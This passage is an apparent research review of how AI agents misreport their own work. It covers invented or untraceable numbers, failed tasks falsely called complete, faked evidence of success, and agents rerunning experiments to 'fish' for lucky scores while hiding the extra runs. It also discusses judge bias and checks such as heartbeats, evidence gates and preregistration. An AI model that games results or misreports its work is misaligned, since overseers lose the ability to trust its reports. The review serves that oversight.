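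The two tests catch different errors. The decoys are mainly useful against invented numbers. Without them, the program would accept 18.9% of numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong; with them, it accepted 1.3%. Invented numbers were rare in the labelled sample, so the decoys helped less there. The context score alone would have certified 95 traceable numbers and 8 unsupported ones, and adding the decoys removed 17 of the traceable numbers but only one of the unsupported ones.

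Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide and evidence as the annotators and asked it to label each number. They compared the methods on 129 numbers that they had not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable and 35 unsupported.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 94 | 33 |
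| The checker | 51 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| The checker and Claude both accept | 51 | 1 |

The checker and Claude were each right about 89% of the time when they accepted a number. Claude found nearly all the traceable numbers, but it let more misattributed ones through. Across all 211 numbers, Claude accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones and the checker accepted 7. The two work best together, because the checker can settle the numbers it certifies and Claude can help decide which of the others a person should examine first. Claude relied on the checker to find the possible sources, so its results don't show how well it would do on its own.

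The researchers also ran the checker on as many submissions as they could, and got results for 99. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. In the labelled sample, the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers for Sol and about half for the other agents combined, so the researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are.

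That explanation is probably incomplete. If 92% of the certifications for GPT-6 Astra are correct, the checker must have recognised at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers, about twice the checker's average rate. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from files whose labels happen to resemble the paper's wording. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also based on only four papers, with 113 numbers in total.

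Claude Opus 5.5 scored very differently with the judge and the checker. In the submissions that the checker completed, its papers passed 93% of the judge's integrity questions, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. Only two or three of the judge's questions per paper are about number traceability, and they mostly cover the main results. Claude Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and be less careful with the rest. However, when the researchers examined 14 of its uncertified numbers, they found some that were traceable and some that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

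### The second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 submissions with the same instructions and questions GPT-6 Astra had used. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of them. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

Random variation doesn't explain the difference, because each judge gave nearly the same answers when it regraded a submission. The two judges agreed on 81% of individual integrity answers, but their pass rates can still differ widely because a submission has to pass every question, about 18 on average. A slightly more lenient judge can more than double the pass rate. For example, if an agent has a 92% chance of passing each of 18 independent questions, it passes all of them 22% of the time. If the chance is 97%, it passes all of them 58% of the time.

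The original judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions, or 84%. In the sample of 30, the second judge passed 7 of the 24 that the original judge had failed and 5 of the 6 that the original judge had passed. If those proportions held for the whole benchmark, the second judge would fail about 62% of submissions. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 30 submissions to cover every agent and left out those with very large files. Still, it suggests that the 84% failure rate partly reflects the judge's standards, although most submissions would probably fail under either judge.

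The ranking changed less, with both judges finding the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's models, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by the open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, which is consistent with a bias towards its own developer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judges also used different software and had access to different files. Human experts did not settle the disagreements, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate.

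### Reporting only the best run

A number can be misleading even if it comes from the run that the paper names. If an agent repeats an experiment many times and reports only the best score, that score will pass a provenance check, because the agent did measure it in the named run.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that reported real numbers for the wrong experiment in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong baseline by inventing a method for further training a language model. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

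When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation could produce a better score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who summarise the same study, add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. In the transcripts, both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its report only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol didn't mention its extra runs in its report at all.

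Little improvement remained after the researchers corrected for this. Fable 5's method gave none. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye counted only the legitimate part of the method and compared scores after similar training times, the figure was 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

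A short calculation shows how repeated runs can make a useless method look good. Suppose the classifier's new schedule has no effect at all, and each run scores 0.81 on average with a standard deviation of 0.01 from random variation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* runs will on average score

0.81 + 0.01 × *e*ₙ,

where *e*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

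| Runs | *e*ₙ | Average best score | Chance that at least one run exceeds 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.810 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.822 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.825 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.829 | 37% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.832 | 68% |

With 20 runs, the agent can expect to report about 0.829. A single run would score that high only about 3% of the time, so a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 runs would reasonably take the score as evidence that the schedule works. If the agent trained the same version again with a new seed, the expected score would be 0.81.

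Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent tests the schedule on four datasets, and scores vary independently and by the same amount on each. The average over the four datasets varies half as much as a single score, so if the agent picks the one run with the best average out of 20, the false gain is about 0.009. If it picks the best run for each dataset, the false gain is about 0.019 on each. The four reported scores may also come from different training runs, in which case no single model achieved all of them.

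Other automated systems have the same problem even when no agent deliberately seeks a lucky score. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise an agent's materials and keep the version that scores best. It retested every version from 16 such runs, with eight attempts per task instead of the original one. It found that the individual choices between versions were no better than chance, and concluded that the recorded gains reflected noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the effect, which it calls "inflation", as accuracy on the examples used to choose the winner minus accuracy on held-out examples.

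Researchers can honestly run an experiment 20 times and keep the best model. They routinely choose a model by its score on a validation set and then report its score on a test set that played no part in the choice. The test score is a fair estimate of that particular model's performance, but it doesn't show that the new schedule is better than the old one unless the old schedule also had 20 attempts.

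## How often it happens, and how agents compare with human researchers

Most measurements of how often agents misreport their work date from the second half of 2026. Some cover research and others software, where a program can check whether the work succeeded. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents chains of engineering requests, with two to four hours for each step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers coding agents that work through a command line, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes agents that carry out everyday tasks in personal apps.

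| Study | Date | Agents | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MLR-Bench* | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | Research tasks with results from invented or placeholder data | 8 of 10 |
| Fei and colleagues | August 2026 | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 | Research attempts with a claim that no run supports | 60.5% |
| *Into the Unknown* | October 2026 | Nine, including GPT-6 Astra | Papers that failed an integrity check | 84% |
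| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | 2026 | Agents from *Into the Unknown* | Reported numbers without a proper source | 25% |
| *FrontierChallenge* | August 2026 | Ten models in Claude Code | Failed scientific tasks that the agent called complete | 75.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues | November 2026 | Nine, including Claude Opus 5.5 | Failed software steps that the agent called complete | 52% |
| *Failure as a Process* | July 2026 | Command-line coding agents | Failed attempts in which the agent faked evidence of success | 26% |
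| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | June 2026 | Agents that state when they have finished | Failed app tasks that the agent called complete | 75.8% |
| OverclaimBench | 2026 | Twelve models | Incomplete file reviews that hid or denied the gap | 80.4% |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | 2026 | Coding agents in real use | Work reports with a false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
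| Transluce | 2026 | Coding agents in real use | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Several of these rates cover only failed attempts, and a different denominator would change them a lot. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, agents failed 65% of the steps and called 52% of those failures complete, so they falsely reported completion in 34% of all steps. Of the steps they called complete, 57% had failed. The 970 *FrontierChallenge* attempts in Claude Code allow a similar calculation.

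| False reports of completion as a share of | *Multi-step SWE* | *FrontierChallenge* |
|---|---|---|
| all attempts | 34% | 66% |
| failed attempts | 52% | 76% |
| attempts that the agent called complete | 57% | 85% |

Someone deciding whether to believe an agent that says it has finished needs to know how often such claims are false. The share of failures that an agent misreports is a better measure of how it behaves when something goes wrong.

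The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per number or per paper. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their checker contained 14,577 numbers, or about 147 each. If each number had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 77% of the papers would contain at least one wrong number.

The studies also define misreporting differently. *Failure as a Process* counts agents that faked evidence of success, which they began to do once they could no longer recover from an error. Zeng and colleagues' rate would also include an agent that sincerely but wrongly thought it had finished, which *Failure as a Process* would not count. Transluce's rate is low mainly because it counts only severe cases.

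Some rates also depend on an LLM judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares what the agent said with the state of the apps' database, so the agent's wording can't affect the result. It found that LLM judges tend to take a confident closing message as evidence of success, so a judge that reads only the transcript may undercount false reports, especially by agents that write confidently.

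None of the studies measures how often agents miss a failed training run. Fei and colleagues come closest. They recorded 12,712 failures across 800 research attempts, and 7.9% of these were engineering problems, such as crashes and numerical errors. But these totals don't show how many of the crashes the agent noticed.

### Whether newer models misreport less

Seeing a trend requires giving several generations of models the same test. *Into the Unknown* is the best available example, and the newest models it tested did much better than the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reported separate results for the judge's questions about whether a paper's description matched its code. GPT-6 Astra failed none of these, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, while the other six agents failed between 56% and 84%. The improvement was not steady, since Claude Opus 5 did no better overall than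 Opus 4.8.

Fei and colleagues tested somewhat older models and found that the strongest ones rarely invented results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did so in 3 of 100 attempts, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. But unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. The researchers predicted that stronger models would still make such claims, because the agents could already compare a report with its files but didn't. The results for GPT-6 Astra count against this prediction. If the researchers were right about the cause, newer models may just make the comparison more often.

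Current models still often say that failed work is complete. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all its steps and 26% of those it called complete without naming a shortcoming. Its statements were therefore informative but far from reliable. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 86% and 82%, so its statements gave almost no information about whether a step had succeeded.

The ranking of developers also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 disclosed specific gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, respectively. Every other model did so in at most 37%, including GPT-6 Astra, which had the best integrity results in *Into the Unknown*.

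Better models may also produce fewer false reports just because they fail less often. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a test of scientific computing tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. If both models misreported half of their failures, false reports would fall from 45% of tasks to about 18%. In practice the drop would probably be smaller, because people give better models harder work.

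Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. Their point applies especially to *MLR-Bench*, and less to *Multi-step SWE*, which tested models from autumn 2026.

### What comparisons with human researchers record

Most comparisons between agents and people in machine learning score the finished product. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. Each agent submitted its own code and a script to run the experiments. The researchers ran this script on a fresh machine, and an LLM judge checked the results against a rubric that the paper's original authors had helped to write. The 20 rubrics contained 8,316 requirements in total.

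Eight machine learning PhD students and graduates attempted four of the papers, with three attempts per paper. On the three papers used for the main comparison, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after an hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favoured the people, because it used their best of three attempts but o1's average. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

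The rubric has three kinds of requirement: the code looks correct, the script ran the experiment, and the output matches the paper's result. None covers whether the agent described its work truthfully. Suppose the photograph classifier crashes for three agents. One reports the crash, one doesn't notice it, and one writes in its notes that the accuracy was 0.84. All three scripts crash again on the fresh machine, so the agents lose the same points.

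The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. That is very short for experiments from conference papers, so many of the scripts probably crashed or ran a much smaller experiment. The scores can't show how many did either, or whether the agents knew.

When Starace and colleagues read some of the agents' logs, they found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, saying either that it had finished the replication or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. The claims to have finished would usually have been false, while the reports of an unsolved problem may have been honest, but the researchers did not count the two separately. They also did not report how often people stopped early or misjudged their progress.

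They then removed the agents' ability to stop and prompted them to work in small steps. Across all 20 papers, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Stopping early seems to have lowered the scores of two of the three models.

In *DSAgentBench* (2026), three people completed 85.09% of the data science tasks, and the best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.70%. A fixed program scored the outcome, so this comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap came from missed failures rather than weak analysis or trouble with the software's menus.

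Agents have outperformed humans in some of the more recent comparisons. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two from spring 2026. In Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision, and did better than a limited human baseline. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, and the agents beat the human baseline.

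A verifier measured the trained model's performance in Anthropic's project, and training speed and model quality in the speedrun. An agent that missed a crash therefore lost only one attempt, and it could miss half of its crashes and still win if it launched enough runs. These wins are good evidence that agents can make progress despite such errors when a trustworthy verifier measures every result, but not that agents notice failures as well as people do.

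Human reviewers don't fully solve this problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe ScientistTwo, a Google system that improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine learning problems. Nine people reviewed 33 of its papers and judged them about as good as accepted papers by humans. But in controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had deliberately inserted into a manuscript, so a paper could do well in review and still contain several false numbers.

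### Two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000

Kirgis and colleagues developed "shadow evaluations" to test agents on research that has no score to optimise. An agent works on the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

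The researchers took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, and full access to a computer and the internet.

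The authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the tabular paper scored 1. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the limited new contribution and the dense writing.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems that came up, so failed jobs were not the reason. In the tabular project, four rented GPU machines kept crashing and restarting because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers had to step in for only one technical problem, a bug in the scaffold. They also extended the deadline by 24 hours, which is included in the six days, and asked for a more readable draft.

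The agents were also fairly careful with their results. In five cases, a subagent invented or misstated a result. The orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five before they reached the final papers. In the tabular project, a new experiment seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the personality project, the agent gave a rival method an equal training budget and weakened its headline claim when the result contradicted it.

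Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed. They found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results to support a more attractive conclusion. Before seeing any results, 7 of their 11 collaborators had predicted selective reporting, and 4 had predicted that an agent would misreport an experiment.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and never returned to them. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, but they responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

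An agent could also report real measurements and still draw an unsound conclusion from them. The tabular agent tried a few internal signals, found that none helped and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Nguyen also pointed out that the main text and an appendix described the detector used for one table in incompatible ways. At least one description must have been wrong or badly worded.

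These results look surprising next to *Into the Unknown*, where all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity check. The repeated reviews and the instruction to double-check subagents may have helped. The two studies also used different criteria. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a result more attractive, while *Into the Unknown* would fail a paper for a single mismatch between text and code. The incompatible descriptions of the detector might have been enough to fail that check.

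A repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar results. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, but it spent all its credits in just over two days and made no new contribution. The study can't establish a rate of misreporting, because it covered only two questions and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It also can't show whether agents are more or less careful than people, because nobody audited the original authors' logs.

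### Errors in human research

Human researchers also publish numbers that can't be right. A program called statcheck looks for p-values that don't match the other statistics reported with them. For example, it would flag a paper that reported a p-value of 0.026 for a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, because the correct two-sided p-value is about 0.036. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2016 study that ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

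This 50% isn't comparable to the 84% of agents' papers that failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. That check compared each paper with the code and logs behind it. Statcheck can flag a harmless typing error, but it can't detect an invented experiment whose statistics agree with one another. A human paper that reported the wrong random seed, or averaged fewer runs than it described, would pass statcheck but fail the integrity check.

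Attempts to repeat published work don't measure how often human researchers report false results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. In another study, researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* from their authors and could reproduce the results of 26%. A failure in either study may mean that the original result was false, but it may also mean that the paper left out a detail or that the authors no longer had the files.

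Surveys of whether scientists have ever fabricated data are no easier to compare with the agent studies. They count people over whole careers, while the agent studies count papers, claims or attempts. The surveys also miss failed runs that scientists never noticed and fabrication they won't admit.

People rarely leave a full record of their work. Benchmarks save an agent's code, logs and commands, so researchers can trace the numbers it reports, but journals seldom have any of these records for a human paper. Some of the apparent difference between agents and people may exist only because agents are easier to audit.

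### How to compare people and agents directly

No published study appears to have counted unnoticed failed runs for both people and agents on the same machine learning tasks. The closest is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), which is from a different field. One scientist and a team of agents in Claude Code studied nanoparticle films at an X-ray facility, in three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours. The researchers then used language models to identify who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error in the transcripts.

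The lead agent introduced between 45% and 61% of the errors, depending on the session, and caught between 41% and 48%. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent checked only the setting and confirmed that it was correct, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid. Agents also caught the scientist's mistakes. Once, when the scientist said that the team had collected no data yet, the lead agent pointed to the files on disk.

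These figures are not error rates for people and agents. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text and had a different job, and so had fewer chances to make a mistake. The data also leave out errors that nobody caught, which matter most here.

A direct comparison would give machine learning researchers and agents the same training jobs, machines and deadlines. The organisers would plant known faults in some jobs. One might stop early after printing a believable accuracy, another might produce a loss that is not a number, and a third might leave an old results file in place. Other jobs would be healthy but look suspicious, for example because buffering delays the log, so that nobody could get a perfect score by calling every run a failure.

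Each participant would then write a short report. Graders who didn't know whether a person or an agent had written it would compare it with the log. If *f* is the share of runs that fail, *u* the share of failures that the participant misses, *m* the share of missed failures that end up in the report as results, and *d* the share of noticed failures that the participant misreports, then the share of runs that lead to a false result is

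*f* × [*u* × *m* + (1 − *u*) × *d*].

For example, suppose 20% of all runs fail and 80% of missed failures end up in the report as results. An agent that misses 30% of failures and misreports 5% of those it notices would report a false result for 5.5% of its runs. A person who misses 10% and misreports 2% would do so for about 2%. Measuring separately how often an agent misses failures and how often it misreports those it notices would also show whether it mainly needs better monitoring or more honest reporting.

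The study would need about 200 failed runs in each group to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 10%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With eight people, as in *PaperBench*, each person would get 25 failed runs. Jobs of five or ten minutes would make this practical, but they would not test whether people or agents stay alert during an overnight run.

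Participants might also be more careful because they know that someone is watching, and recent models often suspect that they are in a test. A laboratory could reduce this problem by sampling failed jobs from its own cluster and checking what its staff and agents later reported about them. Staff and agents would have worked on different tasks, so the laboratory would have to compare jobs of similar length and difficulty.

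## Checks that catch failed runs and unsupported results

A laboratory can start checking its agents before it knows exactly how often they misreport results. Some checks can stop a bad run within minutes, while others work only on the finished paper, after the agent has used up its allotted computing time. The early checks take few resources and are mostly mechanical, but they test only whether a program is running properly.

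### During the run

A heartbeat is a short message that a training script writes at regular intervals, such as the step number and the time after every 100 steps. A second program reads these messages and raises an alarm when the step number stops rising. If the photograph classifier takes half a second per step, a message arrives every 50 seconds, so five minutes without one is a good reason to check the run. An alarm like this would have exposed the three-hour hang on 16 busy GPUs almost at once. The training loop has to write the messages itself, because a separate thread would keep writing them after the loop had frozen.

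Agents can also avoid most of the polling that went wrong in ResearchGym. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lets the agent start a long job in the background and do other work. The harness wakes an idle agent as soon as the job ends, and the agent can then read the exit status. A hung job never ends, so the harness still needs a heartbeat or a time limit.

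A time limit works best outside the agent's control. The notes *karpathy/autoresearch* point out that AutoResearch's five-minute limit is in the code as well as in the agent's instructions, so an agent with a poor sense of time can't overrun it.

When an agent checks a log, it helps to show what has changed since the last check. The agent in the continual-learning case first checked its frozen log at 20:46. If the tool had returned "no new output for 7 hours and 49 minutes" instead of only a timestamp, the agent might have found the buffering theory harder to believe.

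| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | A step number from the training loop and a program that reads it | Crashes, hangs and killed jobs | Runs that continue but learn nothing |
| Time limit | An estimate of the normal duration | Hangs and endless loops | Quick failures; it also kills healthy runs that are slow |
| Comparison of log states | A copy or fingerprint of the previous log | Jobs that have stopped producing output | Jobs that repeat the same warning |
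| Limit on the loss | A threshold | Training that diverges | A loss that stays at chance level |
| Rejection of unknown options | A strict option parser | A misspelled setting | A correct setting that the code never uses |
| Results file written after the last step | An empty output folder at launch | Killed runs and old results | Runs on the wrong data |

The last three checks make a script stop with an error instead of carrying on. AutoResearch's training script, for example, stops if the loss rises above 100. This test is easy to get wrong because in Python, comparing NaN ("not a number") with a number using `>` or `<=` always gives false. The condition `loss > 100` therefore lets a run continue after the loss becomes NaN, while `not loss <= 100` stops it.

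Failing loudly also means leaving out convenient fallbacks, such as the one that replaced the classifier's missing photographs with random pixels.

### Before a claim enters the report

Even when a run passes all of these checks, the agent can still report a number the run did not produce. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that keeps a claim out of the report until a program has found evidence for it. The system relies on MLflow, a common tool that gives every run an identifier and stores its settings, measurements and files.

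The agent first writes a contract that lists the evidence it will produce. For example, a contract for training CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, specifies a run identifier, a validation loss between 0 and 5, at least one completed pass through the data, three files (the model, its metrics and the training log) and the status "FINISHED".

The contract then goes through an approval gate before any code runs. The gate checks that no field is missing, that every metric has a type and a range, and that the agent hasn't left placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7. If they reject it, the agent can revise it up to twice.

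After the code has run, a verification gate queries MLflow:

1. It looks up the run identifier and blocks the claim if no such run exists.
2. It checks that the run's status is "FINISHED".
3. It checks that MLflow has stored every file in the contract.
4. If the contract names required metrics, it checks that each one exists and lies within its range.

If a step fails, the system sends the task back to the stage that seems responsible. For example, if a file is missing, the system tries again to produce the evidence, and if a run is unfinished, it repairs the code. Each stage again allows at most two retries.

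Chen compared three set-ups on eight short tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Set-up | Tasks with verified evidence | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to reflect and self-criticise, no gates | 0 of 8 | The agent claimed success on all 8 |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 | The gate blocked 2 claims |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | The approval gate blocked 1 contract |

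The verification gate alone passed five tasks according to one of the paper's tables and six according to another. Chen counts the two blocked claims as hallucinations and concludes that verification alone leaves a hallucination rate of 25%. But the gate had stopped both claims, so verification alone was enough to keep them out of a report.

The approval gate mainly saved work. In one task, the agent's contract listed eight metrics, but its training code recorded only five. With only the verification gate, the system discovered this after the run. With both gates, it cut the contract to five metrics before the run. However, the approval gate also blocked a task because its contract contained placeholders, even though the task had passed with verification alone. The full system took 26 minutes for the eight tasks, compared with 24 minutes without gates.

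Eight tasks can show that the gates work as designed, but not much more. The tasks took two to eight minutes each, and at least one was mostly set-up work, so they don't resemble an overnight training run. The agent may also behave differently on each attempt, which weakens Chen's argument that one attempt per task is sufficient because an MLflow query always returns the same answer. Even if the eight tasks were a random sample, zero false claims in eight would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 37%.

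The result of zero false claims was also close to guaranteed, because Chen checked for them by repeating the queries that the verification gate had already made. Any claim that passed the gate was almost certain to pass again. The 8 out of 8 without gates is hard to interpret because logging to MLflow was optional in that set-up, so an agent that did the work but didn't log it would count as having made a false claim.

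A larger problem is that the gates check whether evidence exists but hardly check its content. An agent can log an invented accuracy of 0.84 to MLflow and pass. The loss range in the CLIP contract is also very wide. If CLIP trains on batches of 64 image-caption pairs and learns nothing, its loss is about 4.16 (the natural logarithm of 64), well below the upper limit of 5. The gate might not even check this range, because the published procedure looks for a field called "required_metrics" and the example contract calls it "metrics".

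Under the retry rules, the system sends a task back for "contract refinement" when a metric falls outside its range. This can correct a mistaken range, but it also lets an agent widen the range until a bad result fits.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a broader approach, in which a controller checks every stage of a project against a rubric. A rubric can include questions that a database query can't answer, such as whether a baseline is fair. The answers to those questions depend on a model's judgement, as did the checks by the lead agent that caught five false results from its subagents.

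### While the agent plans and writes

An agent can't loosen its criteria after seeing the results if the plan is already fixed. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) fixed their plan in advance for *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, a study of why a small trained model plays a shooting game worse in real time than its teacher, a simple script that reads the enemies' exact positions. Claude and GPT-6 agents did much of the work. They proposed designs, wrote scripts, monitored runs and drafted analyses.

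Before each experiment, the researchers wrote down what they would measure and which numbers would count as success. They then hashed the plan so that anyone could detect a later change. They opened the random seeds for the evaluation games only after that.

The plan mattered when Shin and colleagues retrained the model on situations from its own games. A strong success required the retrained model to come within 2 percentage points of a teacher that waited just as long before each decision, and to meet some other conditions. The model improved but remained more than 2 points behind, so the verdict was "partial success". A later analysis on 29 games put the gap at about zero. Without a fixed plan, an agent could easily have reported that as the main result. The researchers kept the original verdict, partly because other tests still showed a gap.

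Thresholds set in advance can also expose an invalid run. To save time, the researchers tried running three games at once on one computer. They had decided to use this method only if the teacher hit between 86.2% and 89.2% of its shots, as it did when a game ran alone. Its accuracy fell to between 53.2% and 58.3% because the game moved on without a new decision on more than four fifths of its time steps. Nothing had crashed, so an agent without the threshold might have reported a large loss of skill.

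A hash proves that a plan hasn't changed, but not when someone wrote it. An agent could also write ten plans and show only the one that matched the results. Someone outside the project therefore needs to receive the hash before the experiment starts, along with a list of every plan. Shin and colleagues list all 28 of their studies, including some that failed their own calibration and at least one they withdrew.

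They also tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls, which are inputs with known right answers, before running it on the results. For the photograph classifier, a negative control could reveal that the agent is measuring accuracy on the training images by mistake. The agent shuffles the training labels at random and trains until the model has memorised them. Accuracy on real test images should then be about 0.10. If the evaluation function returns 0.95, it is almost certainly loading the training images. The agent's own test could not have found this error because it called the same function twice.

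The project's last rule is that a script calculates every number in the paper from the logged game files, and an automatic gate compares the paper with those files. For the classifier, the agent would write a reference to the average test accuracy of runs B, C and D, and the script would insert 0.812. The agent never copies a number by hand, so it can't copy one from the wrong run, and the script updates the paper when a result changes.

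Using a script to insert numbers from result files into the text requires well-labelled files, and it moves some possible errors from the text into the script. If the script reads the training accuracy by mistake, it will insert the wrong number every time, but a reviewer can find this error more easily by checking which field the script uses. The script can't correct a sentence that wrongly describes three runs as five, unless the number of runs also comes from the files.

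Shin and colleagues report two errors that their checks caught. A statistic on how often the model agreed with its teacher at first included decisions made after the player had run out of ammunition, and an agent shortened a draft of the manuscript without saying so. The checks were useful in these cases, but the human authors also reviewed every design and result, and the number of errors that nobody caught is unknown.

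### After the paper is written

The largest experiment on agents checking one another's finished work is a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms and wrote 936 studies. People provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

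The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. To audit the work, some agents recalculated headline findings from those files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. That is a much better record than the papers in *Into the Unknown*, although the two studies used different tests. Recalculating a result from saved files can expose a copying error or a wrong average, but not a fault in the experiment that produced the files.

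In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. It isn't clear how many errors they left uncorrected. The incentives were unusual because negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so it seems agents were under little pressure to present failures as successes.

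One laboratory founded a journal in the final week, and its agents wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Most referees read only the text. The journal tested such referees on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions of the same drafts:

| Version | Referees raised the objection |
|---|---|
| Flawed draft | 11 of 16 |
| Corrected draft | 10 of 16 |

The agent referees found most of the flaws, but their objections did almost nothing to distinguish flawed papers from corrected ones. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". When corrected papers openly described the limitation, the referees objected to the description.

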